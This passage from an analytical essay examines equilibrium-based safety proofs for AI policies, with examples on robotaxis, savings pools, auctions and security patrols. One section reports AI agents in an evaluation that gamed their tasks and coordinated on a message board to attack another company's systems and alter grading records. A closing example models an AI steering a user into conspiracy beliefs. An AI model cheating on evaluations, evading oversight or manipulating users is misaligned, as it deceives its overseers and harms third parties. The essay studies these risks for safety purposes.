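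The older model does better on mixed human-AI play, but this is weak evidence about how people treat AI, because no person in these data faced an AI model. Zhao and colleagues instead multiplied the frequencies with which people chose each action by the frequencies with which AI models did. This makes the two players' choices independent by construction, as the older model assumes. Both models also fit AI play far worse than human play, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to predict AI agents.

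A verifier would also have to fix the slack in advance, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate it from past play. And a model that predicts one pattern of play can miss the dangerous ones. In the savings pool at a fee of 6 with a slack of 0.5, their rule predicts that the pool fails about 29 per cent of the time, but in the worst case for the same slack it fails 50 per cent of the time.

People can also ignore a change in payoffs that should in theory transform their behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to act as rival technology companies. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and whoever was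 ahead won a prize worth £2. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that probability was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. In equilibrium, players choose Unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, and Safe throughout when it is 90 per cent. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, Unsafe made up 64.0, 55.8 and 56.4 per cent of choices from the second round on at these three risk levels, respectively.

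So a regulator who raised the risk from 60 to 90 per cent, expecting unsafe development to stop, would have seen no change, even though the choice affected players' scores substantially. At 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, compared with 6.8 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

These results may not generalise far. The equilibria come from a list of four strategies, but the real game allows many more. Everyone played only one race, for a few pounds, with little time to learn. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model of learning to the results, and in the best fit, payoffs had very little influence on behaviour. We would expect this from people who are still working out the game, but many people who deal with an AI system will also be new to it.

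In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. A bold or mistaken move by one person can therefore lead the other to choose Unsafe too, so developers shouldn't assume that people make mistakes independently.

### Drivers who learn that a car will yield

On the road, people meet the same AI policy repeatedly and may adapt to it quickly. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled what happens when engineers design autonomous cars to be safe against the worst a human driver might do, so that the cars always yield.

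Zhang and colleagues' simulation gives each driver a reward for each way an encounter can go. At a junction with a stop sign, if the car yields, a human driver gets 65.51 by yielding too and 96.8 by pushing ahead. If the car pushes ahead, the driver gets 17.93 by yielding and −69.23 by pushing ahead as well. A driver facing a car that always yields therefore gets a higher reward by pushing ahead. They prove that under three standard models of how people learn from experience, or any mixture of them, drivers will eventually stop yielding.

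The risk of an accident is 0.00078 per encounter when both yield and 0.00109 when only the car does, so a policy that looked safest at launch becomes about 40 per cent riskier without any change to the car. On other roads, the same shift lowers the risk. In the example of a narrow road under falling rocks, the risk drops from 0.00147 to 0.00134 because the vehicles spend less time settling who goes first. In high-speed lane changes, where slowing down is itself dangerous, it drops from 0.00057 to 0.00044.

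Like the example of the autonomous car on the bridge, this simulation supports checking equilibria. Under a cap of 0.001, the policy would fail such a check at once but pass a trial with drivers new to the cars. The weakness is that Zhang and colleagues assume how people learn instead of observing it. They do cite an experiment in which Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed bots in networks of people, and most people eventually stopped cooperating with the bots that always cooperated.

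Reports about robotaxis fit this account, though they are mostly anecdotes. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, a Texas driver says she goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo robotaxi has the right of way, because she knows it will stop. In WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that when an early Waymo and a human reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go first.

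Waymo has since changed its policy. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a director at the company says it had to make the cars "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. By the company's figures in late 2025, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers did. That is a strong record, but the comparison is with human drivers rather than with Waymo's own first months, so it doesn't show whether other drivers' adaptation raised the risk.

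### Harm on the way to a safe equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy much like Waymo's, in which the car sometimes declines to yield. With their figures for the stop sign, drivers do better by yielding when the car yields less than about 73.6 per cent of the time. If the car stays just below that rate, drivers eventually always yield, and the risk settles at about 0.00086 instead of 0.00109.

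However, drivers take time to adapt. On the day the new software arrives, they still push ahead, as they learned to do with the old cars, and about a quarter of the time the car now pushes ahead too. The risk when neither yields is 0.00147, so the average risk rises to about 0.00119, which is higher than at either the old resting point (0.00109) or the new one (0.00086). The transition would therefore exceed a cap of 0.0011 even though both resting points are below it.

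A pedestrian in the Wall Street Journal's report had a similar experience. He was crossing in front of a Waymo, and it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. This surprised him, and he guessed correctly that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short-term effects can matter a great deal for safety and leave them to future work.

People can also react to a policy before it takes effect. Suppose the AI that runs the savings pool announces today that an exit fee of 6 will apply from tomorrow. The proof for tomorrow's policy is correct, but leaving is still free today. A saver who stays will get 10 if all goes well, but only 2 if they need the money tomorrow. If the chance of needing it is *n*, staying is worth at most 10 − 8*n*, while leaving today is worth 8 if the other saver stays. Once *n* is above a quarter, leaving today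 is better even for a saver who is certain the other will stay. It is also better if the other leaves, because it gives 5 instead of 0. Both savers therefore leave, and the pool fails before the policy takes effect.

American regulators have met this problem with money market funds. From 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission let many of these funds charge for withdrawals or suspend them once a fund's easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of its total assets. In March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds approaching that threshold. The Commission removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions in 2023.

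For the savings pool, developers could start the fee when they announce it. More generally, the game in the proof has to begin when people first learn about the policy, and *p* has to include the announcement and everything the AI does until the new rules apply. This helps with people who foresee the change and respond to it well. It doesn't cover drivers who are still acting on last month's experience, because they are not in equilibrium.

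Learning also does not always lead to an equilibrium. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game in which two players who keep responding to each other's past behaviour cycle through their actions forever. But Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that if everyone follows a simple rule, switching away from an action more often the more they regret having used it, the overall frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. A proof that covers all correlated equilibria would therefore bound the long-run average harm even if behaviour never settled, though the harm on a particular day could be much higher.

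Even settled behaviour may not last. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats equilibria between people and AI systems as temporary, lasting only until some threshold is crossed. For example, a user may rely on a chatbot for months despite occasional errors, then decide after another error that it is unreliable and change habits altogether. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but if it is right, a deployed system will go through transitions repeatedly, not only at launch.

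### Guarantees that do not rely on equilibrium alone

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) combines the two extreme assumptions about people by having each opponent play a best response with a stated probability and otherwise do whatever harms the protected player most. Unlike slack, this allows for behaviour that leaves the person who chooses it much worse off. Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium, whatever probabilities the designer picks.

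As with the rumour, the risk to the savings pool depends largely on whether people make mistakes together. The most harmful thing a saver can do is leave. Suppose that at a fee of 6, each of the two savers leaves with probability 10 per cent and otherwise waits, which is the sensible response. If they act independently, the pool fails 1 per cent of the time. If the same event prompts both to leave, the pool fails 10 per cent of the time, which only just meets the cap.

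One of Ganzfried's examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver's payoff is −1 and the other's is 1. If they crash, each gets −10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each swerves 90 per cent of the time. A driver who thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will go straight out of malice should always swerve. But a sensible opponent's best response to someone who always swerves is to go straight, so Ganzfried's cautious driver ends up in the position of the car that always yields. That may be right for the driver, whose payoff the method protects, but the figures from Zhang and colleagues show that it may or may not be safest for everybody else on the road.

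Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, do not rely on equilibrium and instead require safety at every moment. They draw on control theory, which engineers use to keep aircraft and robots within limits. They start from the idea that an action can look harmless now and still make a later failure unavoidable. A car that accelerates towards stopped traffic has not hit anything yet, but it may already be too late to brake. Likewise, a chatbot that tells a child to microwave food in a bowl has caused no harm until the child picks a metal bowl.

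In Bajcsy and Fisac's method, developers first state a bound on human behaviour, a set of actions that a person might conceivably take in each situation. The developers then treat the person as an adversary who may choose any action within the bound. A situation is safe if the AI can avoid failure forever, whatever this adversary does. As the AI runs, a filter checks each action it proposes. If a fallback policy could still keep people safe afterwards, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it substitutes one that passes the check. They prove that a system which starts in a safe situation stays safe as long as people stay within the bound.

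This covers people's behaviour on the way to an equilibrium as well as at it, so it would rule out the dangerous weeks after a software change if the bound included drivers who were still pushing ahead. The bound is then hard to set, because it can be too wide for any policy to pass or too narrow once people adapt. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative AI to simulate a wide range of human responses, but a simulator trained on past behaviour may also miss the ways people adapt.

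Payoffs can help to set the bound. At a fee of 6, leaving makes a saver at least 1 worse off at any moment, whatever they expect the other to do and whether or not behaviour has settled. A bound can therefore exclude leaving without assuming equilibrium, provided the payoffs are right and nobody knowingly gives up 1 or more. On the bridge, the same reasoning rules out turning back but not going or waiting, so the cars could still meet every time. Bajcsy and Fisac expect systems built on generative AI to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that even strong assurances leave room for rare disasters.

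## When the list of players is incomplete

A proof about equilibria covers only the people in the game, so the second premise requires developers to include everyone whose choices can affect the probability of harm. Developers may know what kind of people will use a system but not how many, or they may know the number but miss that a few users want something unusual, such as to see the system fail. A list that is complete when the proof is written can also become incomplete later, because a policy can attract people who would not otherwise have been involved.

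### Newcomers attracted by the policy

At an exit fee of 6, leaving the savings pool is dominated for both savers, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait. Suppose the pool becomes popular, and a rival fund would gain the pool's customers if the pool failed. The rival offers a saver a free bet that pays 3 if the pool fails.

The proof still holds if only one saver has the bet. That saver now gets 2 instead of −1 when both leave, which beats the 0 they would get by waiting while the other leaves, so leaving is no longer a dominated action for them. But the other saver still does best by waiting, whatever the first one does. The saver with the bet can work this out and therefore waits too, since they get 10 by waiting and only 2 by leaving when the other saver waits.

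If both savers have the bet, the bad equilibrium returns. Each gets 2 when both leave, and a saver who stayed behind would get 0. There is also a random equilibrium in which each leaves 80 per cent of the time and the pool fails 64 per cent of the time. To remove both equilibria, the fee has to exceed 8, and at that fee a saver who withdraws to pay a hospital bill gets nothing. More generally, the fee has to exceed 5 plus the bet's payout, which the developers don't control.

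The rival can also make the run certain, for less money. It promises each saver who leaves slightly more than 8 if the other waits, and slightly more than 1 if the other leaves too. Leaving is now better than waiting whatever the other does, so both savers leave, and the rival pays slightly more than 2 in total. It never has to pay the 8, much as the government in Diamond and Dybvig's model never has to collect its tax. With a fee of *f*, the rival has to pay about 2(*f* − 5), so a higher fee makes the run more expensive. The pool is therefore safe only from outsiders who would gain less than that from its failure, or whose promises the savers don't believe.

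The developers understood what the savers wanted but left out the rival, whose bets change the savers' payoffs. If they add the rival as a third player who can offer bets or stay out, the check fails at a fee of 6, as it should. They can add every other newcomer they think of in the same way.

### Any number of participants

Computer scientists have studied systems with an unknown number of participants for decades under the name *parameterised verification*, which tries to prove a system correct for every number at once. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) build all their agents from one template, which lists the states an agent can be in and what it may do in each. Checking two agents, then three, then four would never end, so they look for a *cutoff*, a number of agents for which a single check shows whether the system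 is correct for any number.

Suppose cars cross a one-lane bridge under a traffic light on a timer, each car reacts only to the light, and the specification is that no two cars ever meet. If two cars could meet when fifty were on the road, they could also meet without the other forty-eight. A proof for two cars therefore covers any number.

The cutoff can be much larger when agents react to one another. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which one agent can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 agents. If that state were dangerous, checks with up to 15 agents would miss it. The paper notes that a cutoff exists for any given system and safety property, but that it may be too large to be useful.

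There is also no general method for finding it. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen first proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Roughly, a large enough group of simple agents can act as the memory of a computer, so a procedure that decided whether every such group was safe could also decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that impossible in 1936. Cutoff results therefore cover only restricted classes of systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio even leave "next" out of their specification language, because statements about the next step can be used to count the agents, which is enough to make the problem undecidable.

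Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, do not use cutoffs, and they state conditions under which their search is correct and certain to finish. In their example, a robot cannon defends a position that attacking robots can reach by two routes. The cannon can block one route and fire on the other, and each shot always hits at least one robot on that route. A single attacker never gets through, but two that arrive together might. The method allows for any number of attackers, but someone must still write a template for each kind.

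The agents in these models follow their templates and don't choose what benefits them most. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) comes closer to game theory. In it, a player called Eve tries to reach a goal against an unknown number of opponents, who may collude and may do anything the rules allow. A proof that Eve wins therefore covers all permitted behaviour without fixing the number of opponents. The paper's algorithms also compute the minimum Eve must know about that number at each point in the game to be sure of winning. Developers could use such a result to decide whether they need to limit entry. Bertrand and colleagues describe these games as one of the few game frameworks in the field, so developers who want to check equilibria for every possible number of players have little to build on.

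Sometimes the payoffs alone determine the outcome. If every saver would lose money by leaving a pool, whatever the others do, then nobody leaves, however many savers there are.

### Players who don't know how many others there are

The players, too, may not know how many of them there are, and their guesses affect what they do. In 1998, Roger Myerson introduced games in which the number of players is random, nobody knows exactly who is taking part, and everyone shares the same beliefs about how many people of each type there might be.

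A player's estimate of the headcount can differ from an outsider's. Suppose a fund is equally likely to have one investor or three. A developer gives the group of three a probability of 50 per cent, but an investor should give it 75 per cent, because a group of three has three times as many people who could be that investor. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the probability of each headcount by the headcount, then divide by the average headcount. If investors panic when they think a group of three is more than 60 per cent likely, a developer who used the 50 per cent figure would fail to predict the panic.

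Myerson used the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals such as phone calls to a switchboard. *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals* (2020) explains that it is the only distribution for which a player's beliefs about the number of *other* players match an outsider's beliefs about the total. This makes the calculations much simpler, but a verifier shouldn't assume a Poisson distribution for that reason alone.

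Analyses of these games usually count only *symmetric* equilibria, in which everybody follows the same strategy, because players who don't know who else is there can't tell the others apart. This restriction matters more for a safety proof. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), for example, follows Myerson in modelling an unknown number of hackers who choose which of two systems to target, and proves a result for every symmetric equilibrium. The restriction excludes arrangements like the one in Nakajima's search problem, where one person always looks on the left and the other on the right. Players who know each other can make such an arrangement, and a proof restricted to symmetric equilibria would not cover it.

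### A few players with unknown motives

Players with unexpected motives need not be malicious. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose users had reasons not to share files and gained nothing obvious by sharing them. Nearly 70 per cent shared none, but the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A model of purely self-interested users would have left out the people who kept the network going.

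Abraham and colleagues ask how many such players a pattern of behaviour can tolerate. A pattern is *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* players can make any of its members better off by deviating together. It is *t-immune* if nobody else is worse off when up to *t* players act arbitrarily. *(k, t)-robust* behaviour combines the two. A Nash equilibrium only has to be 1-resilient.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the difference with people at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group gains by leaving, so staying is *k*-resilient for every *k*. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one person leaves for any reason, everyone else gets 0.

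The savings pool at a fee of 6 is similar. If one saver leaves alone, the other loses 10, so waiting is not 1-immune. But the specification counts only failures of the pool, not the savers' losses, and the pool doesn't fail if only one saver leaves. The useful number for a safety proof is therefore the largest number of players who can act arbitrarily without pushing harm above the cap, assuming the rest respond sensibly. In this pool that number is one, which is why it took two outside bets to cause damage.

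This approach suits unknown motives because, as Abraham and colleagues observe, letting up to *t* players act arbitrarily is equivalent to choosing up to *t* players and giving them any motives. Developers don't have to guess what these players want, but they need an upper limit on how many there are.

The limits can be fairly generous. In one result, Abraham and colleagues consider *n* participants who want to compute something from their private data without a trusted go-between, as rival firms might to work out an industry average. A robust method exists if 3(*t* + *k*) is less than *n*, so 100 participants can tolerate a total of 33 who collude or behave arbitrarily. The result assumes that the participants could do the computation with a trusted go-between and that none of them would rather not know the answer.

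Halpern points out that other games may have Nash equilibria but no robust one. These results also concern one recommended way of playing, which the designer expects people to follow. A guarantee covering all equilibria would need the same tolerance at every one.

Halpern also describes games in which a player suspects that there is a move they cannot conceive of, as a country at war might expect its enemy to have an unknown weapon. The player represents this move by a "virtual move" with guessed payoffs. Developers could similarly add a virtual player. But Halpern's theory includes a modeller who knows the whole game, and when a player is missing from a safety proof, the modeller is unaware of that player. The proof's reliability would then depend on how well the developers guessed what the virtual player can do.

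### A crowd of AI agents

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) applies equilibrium reasoning to a real incident and treats the players' characteristics as partly unknown. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 684 of them joined the attack. The players in Graber's game are these agents rather than people.

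The agents on the board already had answers to their tasks, but they had used a shortcut to get them. They believed the grader might check their method and reject the answers. In the model, the benefit of attacking is a chance to alter the record of how they got their answers, and the drawback is the risk of being caught.

A *mean field game* describes a crowd of interchangeable players, each too small to matter alone, who respond to what the crowd as a whole is doing. Let *h* be the danger that agents see in attacking, and let *r* be how easily they can alter the record, alone or together, when the crowd is at its largest. Graber proves that if the agents' belief that the grader checks is at or below

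*h*/(*h* + *r*),

then the only equilibrium is for nobody to attack. If *h* is 1 and *r* is 3, for example, the threshold is 25 per cent. Cutting *r* to 0.3 raises it to 77 per cent.

Such a threshold exists whatever the agents' own parameters are, but its level depends on them. It also depends on how many agents are present at once, because *r* can grow with that number, which peaked at 572 in the incident. Two of Graber's results avoid this problem. The first is that no agent attacks if all of them are certain that the grader doesn't check. The second is that no agent attacks if the record can't be altered, as long as they see some danger in attacking and aren't certain that the grader checks. Graber recommends making the record unalterable, because an evaluator who announced that nobody was checking would have given up on detecting cheats.

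The model cannot generate the discoveries that drove the attack. About a dozen coordinating agents and their helpers made them, and roughly 700 others used the results. When Graber instead let the crowd make the discoveries, the model got their timing wrong, partly because an agent that expects others to make a discovery would rather wait for it. The versions that fit the record best take the discoveries as given. In one, six discoveries lower the threshold from about 91 per cent to 13.5 per cent. These figures come from fitting the model, since nobody has measured what the agents believed, but they show how badly outdated a proof based on the agents' initial abilities could have become. To keep the guarantee, developers would have to set *r* to the highest level that any discovery will ever produce.

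Graber also takes as given which agents reached the message board, although the design of the evaluation seems to have influenced this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and by OpenAI's count these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Looking for another way to score could get an agent's honest work rejected, but an agent with an impossible task had nothing to lose. So the evaluation attracted players to the game, as the savings pool attracted the rival fund.

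### Several accounts and AI representatives

Developers usually count accounts, and one person may have many. Abraham and colleagues designed their definition of resilience partly for this case. It rules out deviations that benefit even one member of a group, because one player may control all the others. The definition helps only if nobody controls more than *k* accounts.

How much harm extra accounts do depends on the game. At a fee of 6, one person who owns both accounts in the savings pool gets 20 by waiting and −2 by breaking the pool, so they would break it only if an outside bet paid more than 22. With two separate savers, bets of only 1 each are enough to make the run an equilibrium again.

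Fake participants can be very profitable in auctions. Zeng cites an estimate that about 9 per cent of bidders in a sample of eBay's car auctions were fakes. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and each buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. In equilibrium, a buyer who values a car at £10,000 bids £5,000 against one rival and £9,000 against nine. If there is only one real rival, a seller who adds eight convincing fakes gets £4,000 more when this buyer wins. Zeng proves that no revenue-maximising auction that reveals the number of bidders can deter both sellers and buyers from using fakes. An auction with the same payment rule can deter both if it hides the number, because fakes then can't make the competition look stronger. So a designer can sometimes remove the incentive to use fakes without checking anybody's identity.

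When people act through AI agents, developers must also decide who the player is. If the agent does what its owner would want, they can list the owner as a player who responds quickly and calculates well. If the agent pursues something else, the payoffs in the game are wrong. Two savers may also use copies of the same agent. These copies are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, and shared mistakes break the pool far more often than independent ones.

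AI agents could also make it easy to run large numbers of accounts, and a limit on the number of unusual players is hard to defend unless something limits the number of accounts. *Cheating by Duplication* (Afek, Rafaeli and Sulamy, 2017) works out how tight such a limit has to be in several problems where agents on a network must agree on a result. In one problem, the agents combine private inputs into a shared answer, and if nobody knows any limit on the number of agents, every method gives somebody a reason to cheat. A cheating agent can pose as a large part of the network, learn the answer before the other agents do, and change its messages to steer the result.

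Knowing a range for the number of agents solves the problem if the range is narrow enough. Suppose the agents are arranged in a ring and everyone knows that there are at least ten. A method that nobody gains by breaking exists as long as everyone also knows that there are at most 18. For choosing a leader, the maximum is 11. Developers might enforce such a limit with identity checks or a deposit for each account. These measures then become part of *p*, and the game has to include people's attempts to get round them.

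## When the payoffs are wrong

The proof that the savings pool is safe at a fee of 6 relies on payoffs such as the 10 that each saver gets when both wait. Real developers would have to estimate these payoffs, and some estimates would be wrong, so the third premise, taken literally, is almost always false. Developers can replace it with a weaker premise by stating how far off the estimates might be and proving the bound for every game whose payoffs are within that distance of them.

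### A margin for error

If every payoff in the model is within *d* of the true one, then every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the model, with a slack of 2*d*. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof, which starts with an equilibrium of the true game and a player who considers switching strategies while everyone else keeps theirs.

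1. The modelled payoff from switching is at most *d* more than the true payoff from switching.
2. The true payoff from switching is no more than the true payoff from staying, because the players are in equilibrium.
3. The true payoff from staying is at most *d* more than the modelled payoff from staying.

So in the model, the player gains at most 2*d* by switching. This also holds when people randomise, because their payoffs are then averages, and an average of errors can't exceed the largest error.

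A verifier that checks every approximate equilibrium of the model with a slack of 2*d* therefore checks every true equilibrium. It may raise false alarms, but Areyan Viqueria and colleagues show that these occur only at approximate equilibria of the true game with a slack of 4*d*. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to correlated equilibria.

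In the savings pool, developers can calculate the margin. If the other saver leaves, the model gives a payoff of 5 − *f* for leaving and 0 for waiting. The true payoffs could be as unfavourable as 5 − *f* + *d* for leaving and −*d* for waiting, so waiting is still better if the fee exceeds 5 + 2*d*. Waiting has a much larger advantage if the other saver also waits, so that case doesn't affect the required fee. Each extra unit of possible error therefore raises the required fee by two units, which savers who need to leave early must pay.

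At a fee of 6, the proof holds for any *d* below 0.5. At 0.5, leaving and waiting could both be worth −0.5 when the other saver leaves. It is then an equilibrium for both to leave, and the worst-case risk of failure jumps from zero to 100 per cent. The general check with a slack of 2*d* gives almost the same answer for savers who act independently. Its worst-case risk rises to about 2 per cent as *d* approaches 0.5, then jumps to 100 per cent.

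The general check is much too cautious if the savers might share a signal. When *d* is 0.25, it allows a slack of 0.5, which is enough for a shared rumour to break the pool half the time. But leaving is dominated in every game within 0.25 of the model, so no rumour would make a sensible saver leave. Developers should use the direct calculation where they can.

Checking only the model's exact equilibria would be unsafe. At a fee of 5.5, the model's only equilibrium is for both savers to wait. But if the model's payoffs are off by 0.25, a run may be an equilibrium of the real game.

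Payoff errors also add to people's own mistakes. If people may give up as much as *e* on average, the verifier must allow a slack of *e* + 2*d*. At a fee of 6, the pool can withstand either a slack of 0.5, if the savers act independently, or a payoff error of 0.25. With both, a saver who leaves during a run may really lose only 0.5, which the slack permits, so the pool could fail every time.

### Why small errors can cause sudden failures

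A small change in payoffs can abruptly change people's choices. During a bank run, a saver who would lose a penny by withdrawing will wait, but would withdraw if doing so gained them a penny instead. If there are two savers, each one's withdrawal also gives the other a reason to withdraw, so a tiny change in payoffs can create a new equilibrium that is very different from the old one.

Optimisation makes this more likely. Developers who want to avoid unnecessary costs for savers will look for the lowest fee that prevents a run, which is just above 5. At that fee, even a very small error can bring the run back.

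*Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves a related result about *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, much as people respond to an AI's policy. In almost all such games, if the leader's best strategy involves randomising, it is unstable, meaning that a follower who makes a very small sacrifice, perhaps by mistake, can leave the leader much worse off. This happens because the leader can adjust the odds until the follower only just prefers the response the leader wants.

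### Estimating the payoffs

To use any of these results, developers need a value for *d*, and simulation is one way to get it. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider games that are too complicated to write down but can be run in a simulator, which returns noisy payoffs for any combination of strategies. Their methods estimate all the payoffs together, because a single bad estimate could hide an equilibrium.

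The simplest of the statistical bounds they use gives a rough idea of how many simulated runs are needed. Suppose the payoffs from a single run of the savings pool can vary over a range of 20. Estimating all eight average payoffs to within 0.4, with 99 per cent confidence, takes about 9,200 runs for each of the four combinations of actions. Halving the error takes four times as many. Cousins and colleagues need fewer runs because they stop sampling a combination once its payoffs are known well enough, which saves the most runs when some payoffs vary much less than others.

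But this *d* measures the distance between the estimates and the simulator's own averages. If the programmers assumed that savers care only about money, no number of simulations will reveal that some savers also care about not being the last to withdraw.

Developers could instead infer payoffs from what people do, but the same behaviour usually fits many payoffs. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, point out that a game in which every payoff is zero fits any behaviour, since nobody has a reason to switch. They study how many observations it takes to find the whole set of payoffs that fit.

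In Barbara and colleagues' simplest example, a player has two actions and the opponent always does the same thing. If the player always chooses the second action, an observer learns only that it is at least as good as the first. If the player sometimes chooses each, the two must be equally good, because in an exact equilibrium nobody uses an inferior action. But if the player chooses the first action extremely rarely, an observer may never see it and can't tell these cases apart. The example shows that no fixed number of observations is always enough when players are in exact equilibrium.

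The savings pool has a worse version of this problem. Suppose both savers have waited every day for ten years. This suggests that each likes waiting at least as much as leaving when they expect the other to wait. We can't infer from it what they would prefer if they expected the other to leave, because that situation never arose. Whether a run is an equilibrium depends on that preference.

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) suggests measuring the diameter of the set of games that fit the data, which is the greatest distance between any two of them. If distance is the largest gap between corresponding payoffs, and the true game is in the set, this diameter is a safe value for *d*. After ten calm years, the diameter for the savings pool would still be enormous. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) finds that payoffs may be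 only partly identifiable when players try too few of their options. More varied behaviour would therefore help, but developers might have to stage a run to learn what savers want during one.

### Policies that allow for near-best responses

Researchers who schedule security patrols have faced similar uncertainty about how attackers will respond. Software used at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007 chose random patrols on the assumption that an attacker would make the best response to them and break ties in the defender's favour. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) proposes an alternative that prepares for the response that is worst for the defender, among all those that reduce the attacker's payoff by less than a stated amount compared with the best response.

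They tested these methods in a game about pirates, with 218 people playing 2,960 rounds in total. Three pirates guarded eight doors according to fixed probabilities, and each person picked a door to rob. People could see the reward and penalty for every door, and each point was worth 15 cents. The table gives results for the first of four sets of payoffs, in points. The ranges cover four conditions, from people who knew nothing about the pirates' strategy to people who knew the exact probabilities.

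| Responses the guards prepare for | Payoff the guards count on | Choices that gave the guards at least that much |
|---|---|---|
| The best response only | 0.39 | 7.5–20% |
| Any response within 2.5 points of the best | −0.36 | 65–70% |
| Any response at all | −1.63 | 100% |

A proof that assumed best responses would have been wrong about most of these people. When people could see the exact probabilities, the original software earned the guards an average of −2.19. The average was −0.33 for a version that allowed for near-best responses and for people's tendency to assume that all doors are equally well guarded.

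Robust methods did not always win. Pita and colleagues designed three of the four sets of payoffs so that small departures from the best response would hurt the guards. In one of those three, the original software did better when people knew the probabilities, though a retuned version of the robust method later beat it.

The middle row of the table is the most worrying for a safety proof. Rewards and penalties in the game ran from 1 to 10, and even with a slack of 2.5 points, at least 30 per cent of choices left the guards with less than they had counted on. Some of the shortfalls were trivial, such as −0.42 instead of −0.36, but one door left the guards with −4.58. The experimenters had set the payoffs, so these departures came from how people decided, not from wrong payoffs. Developers who also had to guess the payoffs would need a larger slack.

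Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, calculate how much payoff the leader loses through this kind of caution. One slack can cover every reason the follower might not choose the best response, whether the leader has the payoffs wrong or the follower misreads the policy or miscalculates. The loss depends on the *inducibility gap*, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen response better for the follower than the alternatives. With the leader's payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a leader who prepares for a slack smaller than this gap loses at most the slack divided by the gap.

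For example, if the slack is 0.05 and the gap is 0.5, the leader loses at most 0.1 in payoff. The leader can follow the ideal strategy 90 per cent of the time and, for the other 10 per cent, use a strategy that makes the desired response better for the follower by 0.5. The follower then prefers that response by at least 0.05 overall. Once the slack reaches the gap, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly, as the pool's safety does when *d* reaches 0.5.

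Gan and colleagues consider a single follower, who doesn't have to predict anyone else's choices. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies several followers who reach an equilibrium among themselves, which is closer to what an all-equilibria guarantee needs. It uses approximate equilibria instead of exact ones. It describes the theory for several followers as largely open in games that unfold continuously and involve chance.

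### Policies that change what people want

A margin of *d* makes sense if there is one true set of payoffs that developers know imperfectly. But an AI system that talks to people can change what they want or believe, and then the payoffs depend on the policy, which no fixed table can show.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving each person a cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions, and those actions can move the person from one state to another. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it expects to deal with him more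 than twice.

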